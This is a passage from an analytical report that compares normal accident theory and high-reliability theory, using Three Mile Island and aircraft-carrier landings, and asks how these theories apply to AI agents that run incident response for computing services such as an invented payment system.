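# Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory applied to systems managed by AI

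## The question and the terms it uses

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory come from the study of organizations and offer rival explanations of why some hazardous technologies have disasters while others go decades without one. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and published it in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow held that a system will eventually have a serious accident, however skilled its operators, if its parts affect each other in ways nobody planned (interactive complexity) and have no slack between them (tight coupling). High-reliability theory came out of research that Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. They studied organizations, such as aircraft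 carrier crews, that did dangerous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. They concluded that these organizations' practices explain their record and that other organizations can adopt those practices.

The operators in both theories are people. In some industries AI is starting to replace them, and this has gone furthest in computing. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, described software taking over the job of directing the response when a computing service breaks, which engineers used to do.

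Suppose an operator far more skilled than any human runs a hazardous system. The operator never tires, reads every instrument at once and remembers every earlier fault. Would the system's worst accidents stop?

Perrow thought that, for one class of system, operators' inattention or ignorance is the wrong place to look for the cause of most bad accidents, so a better operator may not prevent most of them. *Normal Accidents* (2019), a note from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), summarizes his theory as holding that a major accident in such a system becomes more probable over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". That is a little stronger than Perrow's own later wording, in which the accident is inescapable but may be quite rare. The Berkeley researchers were more hopeful, and their view raises the question of whether an AI operator can work the way a reliable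 organization does. A software operator is also part of the system it runs and can fail like any other part.

### Failures, accidents and defences

A component failure happens when one part of a system breaks down, such as when a car gets a flat tyre. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on the theory, counts the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment as parts, and assumes that any of them can fail. If one or two failures do damage along a path that an expert would have expected, the result is a component failure accident. If several failures interact in a way nobody expected, it is a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident.

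Engineers can find many component failures in advance by considering how each part might fail. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, points out that this method does not work for combinations of failures. A system of 1,000 parts has 1,000 single failures to consider, but it also has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible sets of three, which are too many to check one by one.

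Perrow regarded component failure accidents as preventable and far more common than system accidents. Perrow judged that the Bhopal chemical leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were all avoidable, and that none was truly a system accident. Even on Perrow's terms, then, more skill could prevent a great deal of harm, some of it catastrophic. But Perrow blamed designers and managers as well as workers for those disasters, so a brilliant operator could have controlled only some of the causes.

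Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, defines an incident as an unexpected and unwanted departure from a system's normal behaviour, whether or not it does any harm, and an accident as an incident that causes a real loss. This roughly matches ordinary speech, so slipping on the stairs is an incident, and it is also an accident if the person breaks a wrist. Perrow wanted to explain how incidents become accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarizes the answer as a local failure that spreads and disrupts or damages the larger system.

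A cascade is a series of failures in which each one sets off others. For example, a late train occupies its platform, so the train behind it waits outside the station. The second train's driver then runs out of legal working hours, so a third service never leaves.

An operator is whoever runs the system from minute to minute, like the driver of a bus. Perrow included airline pilots and ships' officers, and noted that investigators generally blame operators first. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a teaching note on Perrow's 1984 book, gives the useful rule of thumb that if operators get the blame for most accidents in some type of system, they may be facing an impossible task, and the fault may lie in the design. Replacing a human with something better helps with accidents caused by human limits, but it helps much less if nobody could do the job.

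Redundancy is having a second part, person or check that does the job if the first one fails. Examples are a spare house key left with a neighbour and a second nurse who checks a dose. Perrow's book opens with a morning of trivial failures that each have a backup, but the backups fail too. As Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells it, somebody due at an interview breaks the coffee pot and then gets locked out with the car keys still indoors. A neighbour's car won't run because its generator has failed, and the buses are on strike.

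The failures that morning happened together by chance. In a common-mode failure, one cause disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. Two alarm clocks on the same wall socket will both fail to ring after a power cut. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had fitted new oil plugs to each of them without the sealing rings. Suppose that any one engine fails by chance on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three engines fail together on one flight in a trillion. That figure is wrong if the same mechanics make the same mistake on every engine.

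Slack is spare time, stock, capacity or distance that lets somebody catch a failure before it spreads. Leaving for the airport an hour early gives you slack. Air traffic controllers create it by keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake. Organizations cut slack because it costs money. SINTEF gives the example of just-in-time production, in which a factory saves on storage by holding almost no stock but is more exposed when a supplier fails to deliver.

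The last two terms, reliability and safety, cause the most trouble. Reliability is doing the specified job consistently, and safety is freedom from unacceptable loss. A car that won't start is unreliable but safe, while a car that starts every morning but has no seat belts is reliable but unsafe. Dulac and colleagues argue that researchers on high-reliability organizations confuse the two. Their best evidence that this is a mistake is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals that the software was built to treat as a touchdown, so it shut off the engines and the craft crashed. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not anticipated how they would interact.

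An operator can also be safe without being reliable. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring procedure, which made them unreliable in the strict sense. An AI operator's success rate on assigned tasks measures its reliability, so even a perfect rate does not establish whether the system around the AI is safe.

### AI agents, and three degrees of management

An AI agent is an AI model, now usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, that uses software tools to work in steps towards a goal it was given. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, where a designer fixes the steps beforehand, and from assistants, which mainly converse with a user. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, part of the documentation for a commercial agent, contrasts the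 agent with an ordinary script. A script runs the same action regardless of the circumstances, whereas the agent might respond to the same symptom by restarting a program on Monday and adding capacity on Tuesday, depending on what it found. Companies want agents because they can adapt in this way, but this also makes them harder to supervise. Xian and colleagues note that monitoring a general-purpose agent takes a lot of resources because it can take so many different actions.

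In an AI-managed system, AI monitors, diagnoses and acts while the system is running, with or without human approval of each act. A household thermostat does not qualify, because it monitors and acts but does not diagnose. A factory that an AI laid out but people run does not qualify either. In computing, the person who does this job is the on-call engineer. *SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes what that engineer must do quickly when a large database fails: reason over many kinds of measurements, run diagnostic queries and coordinate with other teams.

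AI can take over this work to three degrees, and each is in commercial use in 2026.

At the mildest degree of AI management, AI advises and a person decides. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, gives an example from the Amazon team that runs the service behind Kiro, a coding tool. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from one of the service's AI models were stalling partway through. An agent with read-only access to the team's systems investigated, ruled out competing explanations, and posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read it and typed a one-sentence decision. Overall, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information.

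The engineer in that story kept the decision but worked from a brief that the agent had written. The protection a human provides therefore depends on whether a tired person can spot a wrong diagnosis. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates AI as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causes from correlations. An AI with those abilities would sometimes write a confident brief that gives the wrong cause.

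In the middle degree, AI acts after a person approves the action. A worked case on Microsoft's technical community site describes a web application that could not reach its database. Microsoft's agent found that the database did not accept connections over the public network and that the application had no private route to it. The agent proposed several repairs, from a fast one that opened the database to public access to a slow one that built a private connection. The author wanted the service back quickly and approved the fast repair, which the agent had rated only moderate for security. The agent then carried it out.

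At the far end, AI acts alone and reports afterwards. The largest published example is Microsoft's use of the same agent on its own systems. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) gives a total of more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services, with up to 50% resolved without human intervention. The source is an advertisement, and "up to 50%" gives only a maximum. Microsoft also doesn't break the incidents down by seriousness, so those resolved without human intervention could be mostly minor faults. Still, at that scale, acting alone is routine for the agent.

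Moving between the degrees is easy because they are settings in Microsoft's product. Microsoft's *Run modes* page advises customers to begin with approval for every infrastructure change, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then let it act alone on the kinds of case they consistently approve. It recommends keeping approval for incidents on live systems, yet it lists acting alone as the default for an incident response plan. Building trust gradually is sensible for common faults, but a few weeks of approvals will include few or no examples of the rare combination of failures that worried Perrow, so they are poor evidence of how the agent would handle one.

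### An online payment service

This report compares the theories on AI management through one invented case, a payment service that online shops use to take money from their customers' cards. The service's servers receive each payment, ask the customer's bank to approve it and record the outcome in a database. Monitoring software raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as payments slowing down or the banks' replies no longer arriving.

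AI agents do the work that on-call engineers once did. An agent reads the alert, searches the logs, checks whether anyone has recently changed the software, and settles on a likely cause. It can then restart a server, reroute payments to other servers, or write a software fix and deploy it (put it into live use). Afterwards it checks whether the alert has cleared. It can also call a person but is not required to.

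Most of this already exists. Microsoft's documentation describes its agent restarting a service that has run short of memory and confirming that the restart worked. *Stories from the Factory Floor*, a September 2026 account by the software company LaunchDarkly, describes three agents that go from an alert to a proposed code change without routine human intervention. The invented service's agents also deploy the change, and the service is less cautious than Microsoft advises for live systems.

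A card payment service is much less dangerous than a reactor, because nobody dies when a payment fails. It still fits normal accident theory, because Perrow listed banking and financial systems among those that are both complex and tightly coupled. A slow server is an incident, while an accident would be thousands of customers paying twice or shops losing a day's sales. A second group of servers provides redundancy, unless both groups run the same faulty software. Payments that can wait a few minutes in a queue provide slack. An agent that reroutes traffic away from a slow server may overload the next one and start a cascade. An agent assigned to keep payments moving could do so without a lapse while the service charged every customer twice.

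## Perrow's theory of normal accidents, 1979 to 1984

Perrow studied organizations, and industrial accidents were a new subject for him when a US government commission asked for his help with its inquiry into Three Mile Island, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. The Three Mile Island accident prompted his theory but also exposes some of its weak points.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

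In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, pumps move water at high pressure through the core, which heats it. This water then heats a second loop of water, which boils and drives a turbine. At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. Workers had been clearing a blocked filter on that loop, and a little water had probably leaked into the air lines that operate the filter's valves. The turbine shut down automatically within two seconds and the reactor a few seconds later, as designed. But a reactor keeps giving off heat after it shuts down, so the core still needed cooling.

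Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of their two pipes blocked the water. Somebody had probably forgotten to reopen the valves after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and the operators missed the other for eight minutes. Meanwhile the pressure around the core had risen, and a relief valve had opened to let off steam. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed.

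Perrow reports in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that the plant added that light after the valve had failed once before at this reactor. The light showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal to close.

Cooling water escaped through the open valve for two hours and 22 minutes. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal running, so a gauge seemed unnecessary. The operators relied on the gauge of a connected tank, the pressurizer, which normally holds a cushion of steam above its water. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water from the core into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore rose while the core was losing water.

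The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill up, because without the steam cushion a shock in the pipes could break them. Emergency injection pumps had come on automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. About four and a half minutes into the accident, an operator shut off one of these pumps and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute, which left the core with too little water.

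Some readings did point to the leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve was unusually hot, but it had run hot for weeks because a valve had been leaking slightly. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the printer that logged the plant's readings fell an hour and a half behind. The main cooling pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators switched them off, as they had been trained to do.

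At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak. Perrow credits the insight of someone who had just arrived, without whom the whole core might have melted. More than half of the core did melt, but the harm outside the plant was slight. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received about 1 millirem of radiation on average, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

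### Why Perrow blamed the system

The president's commission on the accident concluded that its major cause was inappropriate action by the plant's operators. Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, also blamed them. Perrow disagreed, writing in his 1984 book that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Perrow counted four failures: the loss of normal cooling, the closed emergency valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Each alone would have been easy to handle, and three had happened before. The operators could not see that all four had happened at once, and the instruments gave them a plausible but false picture.

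Perrow called most of the operators' mistakes retrospective errors, meaning that an action became an error only once somebody understood the accident. The best evidence is how other people handled the same problem. In September 1977 the operators of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had similar equipment, also cut back the injection pumps when a relief valve stuck open. The plant was running at only about 9% of capacity, and they found the valve before the core was damaged. Some of Babcock & Wilcox's experts shared the operators' fear of filling the pressurizer. After Three Mile Island the company told plants to keep the pumps running, but Perrow reports that this advice proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the company moved back towards its old instructions. The right action depends on the kind of accident, and operators have to act before they can know which kind they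 are facing.

I find this persuasive about blame, but less so about whether anybody could have foreseen the accident. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants, and the memo was still moving between departments when Three Mile Island failed. An engineer at another utility had described much the same sequence of events in a report that reached the NRC in 1977. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, questioned whether Perrow's main example fits the theory.

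Perrow replied that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety events a year, and no operator could have remembered them all and picked out the right one in an emergency. This explains why the warnings failed, but it also means conceding that people outside the control room had foreseen the interaction. The accident was therefore foreseeable, though its operators did not foresee it.

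### Complex interactions and tight coupling

The 1981 article treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as roughly the same thing. By 1984 Perrow had distinguished the two, and that distinction became the core of the theory.

A linear interaction is either expected, as part of the normal sequence of work, or easy to see even if nobody planned it. The 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of a crane operator who sees the cable fail while a heavy load hangs over a boiler. Nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but what happened is easy to understand. A complex interaction is unfamiliar or unexpected, and the people involved either cannot see it or cannot immediately understand it.

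Perrow uses the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* to show how an interaction can be hidden. The ship scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The oil tank and the pump room were connected only by being next to each other. The crew then sprayed water on the fire, which spread the oil.

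Linear interactions make up the great majority in every system, so complexity is a matter of degree. As Ohio University puts it, the systems prone to these accidents may have 90% linear interactions where safer ones have 99%. Perrow listed marks by which to recognize each kind of system:

| More complex | More linear |
|---|---|
| Unrelated equipment sits close together | Equipment is spread out |
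| One part serves several others, so they can all fail with it | Each connection has its own purpose |
| Subsystems connect to each other | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes for staff or materials | Easy substitutes |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls that affect each other | Controls that each do one job |
| Indirect information about what is happening | Direct information |
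| Limited understanding of the process | Thorough understanding |

Three Mile Island had several of these features. The operators had to infer the water level in the core from the level in a separate tank, the pressurizer, and the same injection pumps cooled the core and filled the pressurizer.

Perrow made a similar list for coupling:

| Tighter coupling | Looser coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The process can pause |
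| Steps must follow a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method works | Several methods work |
| Little spare stock, equipment or staff | Some to spare |
| Backups exist only if designers provided them | People can find backups on the spot |
| Substitutes exist only if designers planned them | People can improvise substitutes |

A university is loosely coupled. If a lecturer is ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can have it the next week. Operators cannot postpone a chemical reaction in this way, but they can sometimes improvise even in a tightly coupled system. At Three Mile Island, they kept water circulating with two pumps not designed for that job. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

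### The chart, and the charge of circularity

Perrow charted systems by their interactions, from linear on the left to complex on the right, and their coupling, from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Nuclear plants are in the top right corner, with the most complex interactions and the tightest coupling. Aircraft, chemical plants and space missions are in the same quarter. Dams are at the top left because one failure quickly causes others, but in ways engineers understand. Most manufacturing is at the bottom left because an assembly line can be stopped and a fault at one station seldom has unexpected effects at another. Universities are at the bottom right because they have many unexpected interactions but plenty of time to deal with them.

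Perrow placed two of the systems near the middle of his chart. He judged mining to be slightly more complex than linear, because gas can build up and explode in unexpected parts of a mine, but fairly loosely coupled, because workers can usually seal off the affected area. Air traffic control was near the centre because spacing rules and narrow routes had given controllers more slack and fewer surprises. A system can therefore move on the chart if people redesign it.

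The positions were Perrow's own judgements, and at least one changed. The book puts mining slightly on the complex side, but his later encyclopedia entry calls it a linear system. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, argues that chemical plants are less tightly coupled than Perrow thought because they have designed buffers.

A deeper problem, which Perrow admitted in a footnote, is that the chart might be circular. If an analyst calls a system complex because its accidents have baffled people, then the claim that complex systems have baffling accidents is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything about the next system.

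Using the lists of characteristics, an engineer can classify a system before anything goes wrong by looking for shared pipes, fixed sequences and missing gauges. But the classification is independent of accidents only if the analyst scores the system without knowing its accident record, and Perrow knew a great deal about the records of the industries on the chart. Engineers later criticized the chart's categories, and other researchers tried to test it with statistics.

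### The argument that accidents are inevitable

The argument has four premises and applies only to systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

1. Any part can fail, so over a long enough period several small failures will happen together.
2. In a complex system, some combinations of failures will interact in ways that nobody foresaw, so nobody can have planned or trained for them.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening, and there is little room to improvise.
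4. Adding safety devices does not solve this, because each device is another part that can fail and can interact with the rest.

Perrow concluded that such a system will sooner or later have a system accident.

The fourth premise is the most surprising, and Perrow supported it mainly with cases. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, a safety committee insisted on adding pieces of zirconium sheet as a precaution. One tore loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. In the Ranger moon programme, a short circuit in a safety device drained a spacecraft's power before it reached the Moon. These cases show that safety devices can cause accidents, but not that they cause more than they prevent, and Perrow accepted that backup systems help. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that safety devices cannot remove the risk entirely.

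"Inevitable" here means certain over enough time, not frequent. Perrow compared it to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." If the chance of an accident in one year is *p*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. If each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, one plant running for 40 years has about a 4% chance of an accident, and a hundred such plants have about a 98% chance of at least one between them. The owner of a single plant could therefore reasonably expect never to have an accident, even though the industry was almost certain to have one.

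The arithmetic works only if the yearly chance stays above some minimum. If it started at 1 in 100 and halved every year, the total chance would never exceed 2%, however long the plant ran. Perrow's premises are a reason to think such a minimum exists as long as the system stays complex and tightly coupled, but they do not specify how high it is.

An inevitable accident is not necessarily a catastrophe. Ohio University reports Perrow's estimate that about 10% of the roughly 3,000 events that US nuclear plants reported each year were accidents, and that 5% to 10% of those were system accidents. That is 15 to 30 system accidents a year, none of which is known to have injured the public. A catastrophe also requires bad luck outside the plant, such as wind blowing toward a town while its residents are asleep. After the Bhopal leak, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over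 20 years that had the same potential to kill.

This makes the theory hard to refute by pointing to a good safety record, because a decade without major accidents is compatible with it. Official forecasts have been no better a guide. According to a 1985 review of the book in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, the NRC had just estimated a 50% or greater chance of a nuclear accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005. Three Mile Island is still the worst accident at a US commercial reactor.

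### Who should make the decisions

Perrow also argued that no way of organizing authority suits a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment need to make decisions on the spot, because they are the most likely to notice and understand small failures that interact unexpectedly. They must be free to try something that is not in the manual. A tightly coupled system needs central command, because there is no time for discussion, the steps must happen in the right order, and a local fix can do damage elsewhere that only someone with a view of the whole system could predict. A dam can have central command and a university can leave decisions to its departments, but a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs both arrangements at once. Perrow thought combining them was difficult and perhaps impossible, and found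 that risky systems usually erred towards central control because designers and managers preferred it.

Shaba gives a later example of too much central control, from the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. An engineer stood beside the switch that would disconnect the rig from the burning well, but waited for permission. One colleague told him to go ahead, and another shouted that he needed the installation manager's approval. Letting him decide would have saved time, but the same rule would also let one frightened person disconnect a rig by mistake.

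The same choice would arise in the payment service described earlier. The agent working on a slow server may be the first to detect something odd there, but it cannot determine from that server alone whether moving the traffic will overload the others.

### What a better operator could change

In the 1999 edition, Perrow wrote that "better training alone will not solve the problem", for four main reasons. CAIDA, a US internet research group, quotes the passage.

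Training can cover only accidents that somebody has thought of. The nuclear industry trained operators for accidents with one main cause, because the number of possible accidents with several causes was almost limitless.

Operators also explain strange readings in familiar terms. One supervisor at Three Mile Island testified that "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". More training in familiar accidents can strengthen this tendency.

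Some mistakes are slips that training seems unlikely to prevent. The plant had one or two thousand valves, and staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times for no good reason.

The last reason is that sometimes nobody understands the process. Perrow describes a chemical plant where operators judged a change in fuel pressure by watching a temperature. After a serious accident, engineers learned that under some conditions extra fuel went unburned and did not affect that temperature, so an operator who read the instrument correctly would still have misjudged the pressure. The plant's engineer wrote that a system needing "superhuman operators" to keep it safe should be modified.

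The first three reasons are largely about human limits, which a much better operator might not have. It could remember every reported event and check every valve each minute, and it might consider a strange explanation as readily as a familiar one. Only the fourth is entirely about the state of knowledge, and no operator could overcome it until somebody ran the right experiment.

Perrow's definitions allow for this. An interaction is complex partly because the people involved cannot see or understand it quickly, so whether it counts as complex depends on who is running the system. Coupling also depends on the operator. Ohio University describes a system as loosely coupled if events are slow "on the scale of human thinking times", and a faster thinker would have more time in the same plant. A better operator could therefore move a system down and to the left on Perrow's chart without any physical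 change to the plant.

Three Mile Island suggests that the effect could be large. Control room instruments showed low pressure in the core, a rising water level in the pressurizer, a very hot drain pipe and water collecting in the basement, which together pointed to a stuck valve. Operators at Davis-Besse had quickly identified a stuck valve at their plant, and closing the backup valve early at Three Mile Island would have made the accident minor.

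Several of Perrow's marks of complexity, though, such as shared parts, crowded equipment and connected subsystems, are physical features of the plant that a better operator would not change. The better operator would also have needed authority to break the rule against filling the pressurizer, which was there for a good reason. And if a system is safe only with a brilliant operator, that operator's mistakes become a new way for accidents to happen.

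### Which technologies to give up

Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable, so he asked which technologies were worth having anyway. He ranked them by how many people they could kill, through either system accidents or component failures, and by how much it would cost to do without them. He would abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons because they could do enormous harm and he thought the world could replace them or do without them. He would restrict some shipping and some genetic research, making them safer at considerable expense. He would keep and improve chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and road travel.

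This list does not follow from the chart alone. Aircraft and chemical plants are in the same quarter as nuclear plants, but Perrow would keep them. He treats nuclear power differently because of the size of the possible disaster and his concern for people who never agreed to the risk, including future generations. Someone could accept his whole theory of accidents and still favor keeping nuclear power because they judged the alternatives worse.

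Perrow's weighing of costs and benefits is the weakest part of the book. He counted only accidents, leaving out ordinary pollution, and named safe coal-fired plants among the alternatives to nuclear power. The omission favours coal, which does most of its harm through pollution in normal running. The Columbia review called his brief treatment of everyday pollution "strangely myopic" and noted that he himself described the weighing as impressionistic.

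The theory also supports milder measures than abandonment. Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, notes that much of the book criticizes bad management and pressure to keep production going, and implies that better incentives would make many of these systems safer even though some accidents would remain. In the later encyclopedia entry, Perrow recommended making companies pay for the harm they cause, building smaller plants, moving them away from cities and loosening the links between their parts. One of his examples was storing spent nuclear fuel on top of the reactor, for which he saw no engineering need. He also accepted that people might in time find ways to make nuclear plants highly reliable.

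## Research on high-reliability organizations, 1984 to 2008

The Berkeley group began its research in 1984, the year Perrow's book appeared. La Porte was a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, Roberts a psychologist and Rochlin a physicist. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte got the team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers.

Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* that the project's researchers decided at the outset which organizations counted as highly reliable, rather than measuring reliability across a sample. They looked for organizations that society would not allow to fail, because a single bad error could end the whole industry. The first three cases were the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and peacetime flight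 operations on the carriers *Enterprise* and *Carl Vinson*. The researchers later added PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, but they never counted NASA as a high-reliability organization.

Studying successful organizations can show how they work from day to day, but it provides only weak evidence that any particular practice makes them reliable. Critics later objected that the group had selected its cases for success. Rochlin thought "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term than "high reliability," which sounds like a fixed, measured standard.

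The group also studied only parts of each organization, which need not represent the whole, as *Organizing for Reliability* points out. The flight deck of the *Enterprise*, for example, had a superb record, but the ship ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, suggested that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually separate, may have been partly to blame. The bridge, where officers steer the ship, followed more formal rules than the flight deck, and Roberts thought it would benefit from working more like the flight deck.

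### A landing on an aircraft carrier

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier has to stop within a short stretch of deck. A hook under its tail catches one of four steel cables, each connected to an engine below deck that absorbs the pull. Sailors have to set every engine for the weight and speed of each incoming aircraft. If they set it for too heavy an aircraft, the cable can tear the hook out, and if they set it for too light a one, the aircraft can roll off the deck into the sea. On a busy day they make between 600 and 1,000 of these settings.

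Someone first identifies the incoming aircraft. Four separate teams in different compartments then set the four arresting-gear engines by hand. The tower that oversees flying and the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot down, both repeat the settings. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the same communications net.

At first the researchers could make little sense of the constant talk on these nets. They came to think that experienced sailors were listening mainly for anything that did not fit the normal routine, and the sailors reacted almost instantly when they heard it.

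Because the teams work separately, one team's mistake affects only one cable. All four engines can be set wrong at once only if the tower makes the mistake, for example by naming the wrong aircraft. The Navy put several more independent checks in the tower to catch this kind of common-mode failure.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who sees something dangerous has a duty to suspend flight operations immediately, without asking a superior. Officers may later review and even criticize the decision, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praise a sailor who was right. This makes sense because a needless stop delays some aircraft, while a sailor who keeps quiet may let one crash.

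By April 1987, when the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th landing, its crews had made about a million engine settings, and no recorded wrong setting had cost the ship an aircraft. If the true rate of such losses had been above about three per million settings, the chance of a run that long without one would have been less than 5%. For the whole fleet, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that about one setting in a million was wrong, went uncorrected and had serious consequences, based on senior sailors' recollection of six or seven such errors in 20 years.

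The Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so the dozen listeners might have caught one a year or ten a day. Without a count of these corrections, it is hard to tell how much of the safety record came from redundancy and how much from four teams who seldom made mistakes.

The Navy's longer record raises a similar problem, because better equipment must account for some of the fall in aircraft losses. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. In the decades after the Second World War, its carriers got angled decks, a lens system that helps pilots judge their approach, and radar control of landings.

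### How a crew of newcomers stays reliable

Carrier crews are young. About half the officers leave each year, and almost the entire crew changes every 40 months. Air traffic control and the electricity companies, by contrast, selected people carefully, trained them for a long time and kept teams together.

The carriers' manuals can't make up for crew turnover. Rochlin and colleagues called them "the book of historical errors" because they forbid actions that have gone badly before but do not explain how to run the ship as a whole. That knowledge comes from experienced crew members. Chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted sailors, spend years in one specialty and move between similar ships, and many officers have served on other carriers. Newcomers also arrive a few at a time, so there is usually somebody aboard who can teach them, and nearly everyone is learning one job while teaching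 another.

The researchers came to think turnover helped make aircraft carriers reliable. Young officers question the old ways and chiefs defend them, so the crew keeps re-examining even standard procedures. In a stable job with little variety, people can become complacent. This is plausible, but turnover can't be necessary, because air traffic control had a stable workforce and the researchers counted it as a success too. Carriers and air traffic control both did a great deal of training, which is more likely to be the cause.

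Training also gave the carriers redundancy without extra people. A ship has no room for spare departments, so the Navy ran some units below capacity, which let them take over a failed unit's work without becoming overloaded. It also relied heavily on people who knew a second job and could form a replacement team in an emergency. The first method is a form of slack, which an engineer running the invented payment service would create by keeping each server well under full load. The second takes less space but demands more of each person.

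### Who decides when the pace rises

Perrow doubted that one organization could combine local decisions with central command. The Berkeley researchers replied that it can provide them at different times.

Aircraft carriers have a steep formal chain of command. The researchers often found the salutes and formal orders they expected, but flight operations were much less hierarchical. Events on deck moved too fast to refer decisions upwards, so the people who could see a problem dealt with it. One senior officer said the ship had several organizations laid over the formal one, with officers changing roles many times in a busy day. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, credit La Porte and Paula Consolini's 1991 study with identifying this ability to switch from clear lines of command to informal, decentralized decisions in demanding situations, without an order from above.

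The 1989 San Francisco earthquake cut off power to many customers of the electric utility PG&E. Line crews, switching station staff and dispatchers largely organized the repairs themselves. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure in high reliability* (2017) quotes the unit's director on why it went well: "mainly we supervisors just stayed the hell out of the way."

Rochlin and colleagues called formal rank the lubricant for informal arrangements. Because everyone's rank was settled, an officer lost nothing by deferring to a chief who knew more. Officers of equal rank competed for good ratings, but they all did better when the whole unit did well, and the researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information.

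An organization that can switch between central control and local judgement escapes Perrow's dilemma if its system needs them at different moments, but not if it needs both within the same few minutes. The operators at Three Mile Island needed both at once, because they had to improvise immediately without causing damage elsewhere in the plant.

A sailor's authority to stop flying on an aircraft carrier is an easier case than the one Perrow feared, in which nobody could predict how a local decision would affect the rest of the system. Everyone on a carrier knows that when flying stops, aircraft wait, or go round and try again while their fuel lasts. A reactor can't be stopped as simply, because its core needs cooling after it shuts down. The carriers are therefore good evidence that authority can move quickly, but weaker evidence that moving it would save a system that can't pause.

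### The five processes

The Berkeley studies mostly described arrangements such as ranks, backups and training. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld looked instead at what people in reliable organizations pay attention to. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, describes five processes that produce "collective mindfulness", a group's detailed awareness of what is going on and its ability to act on it.

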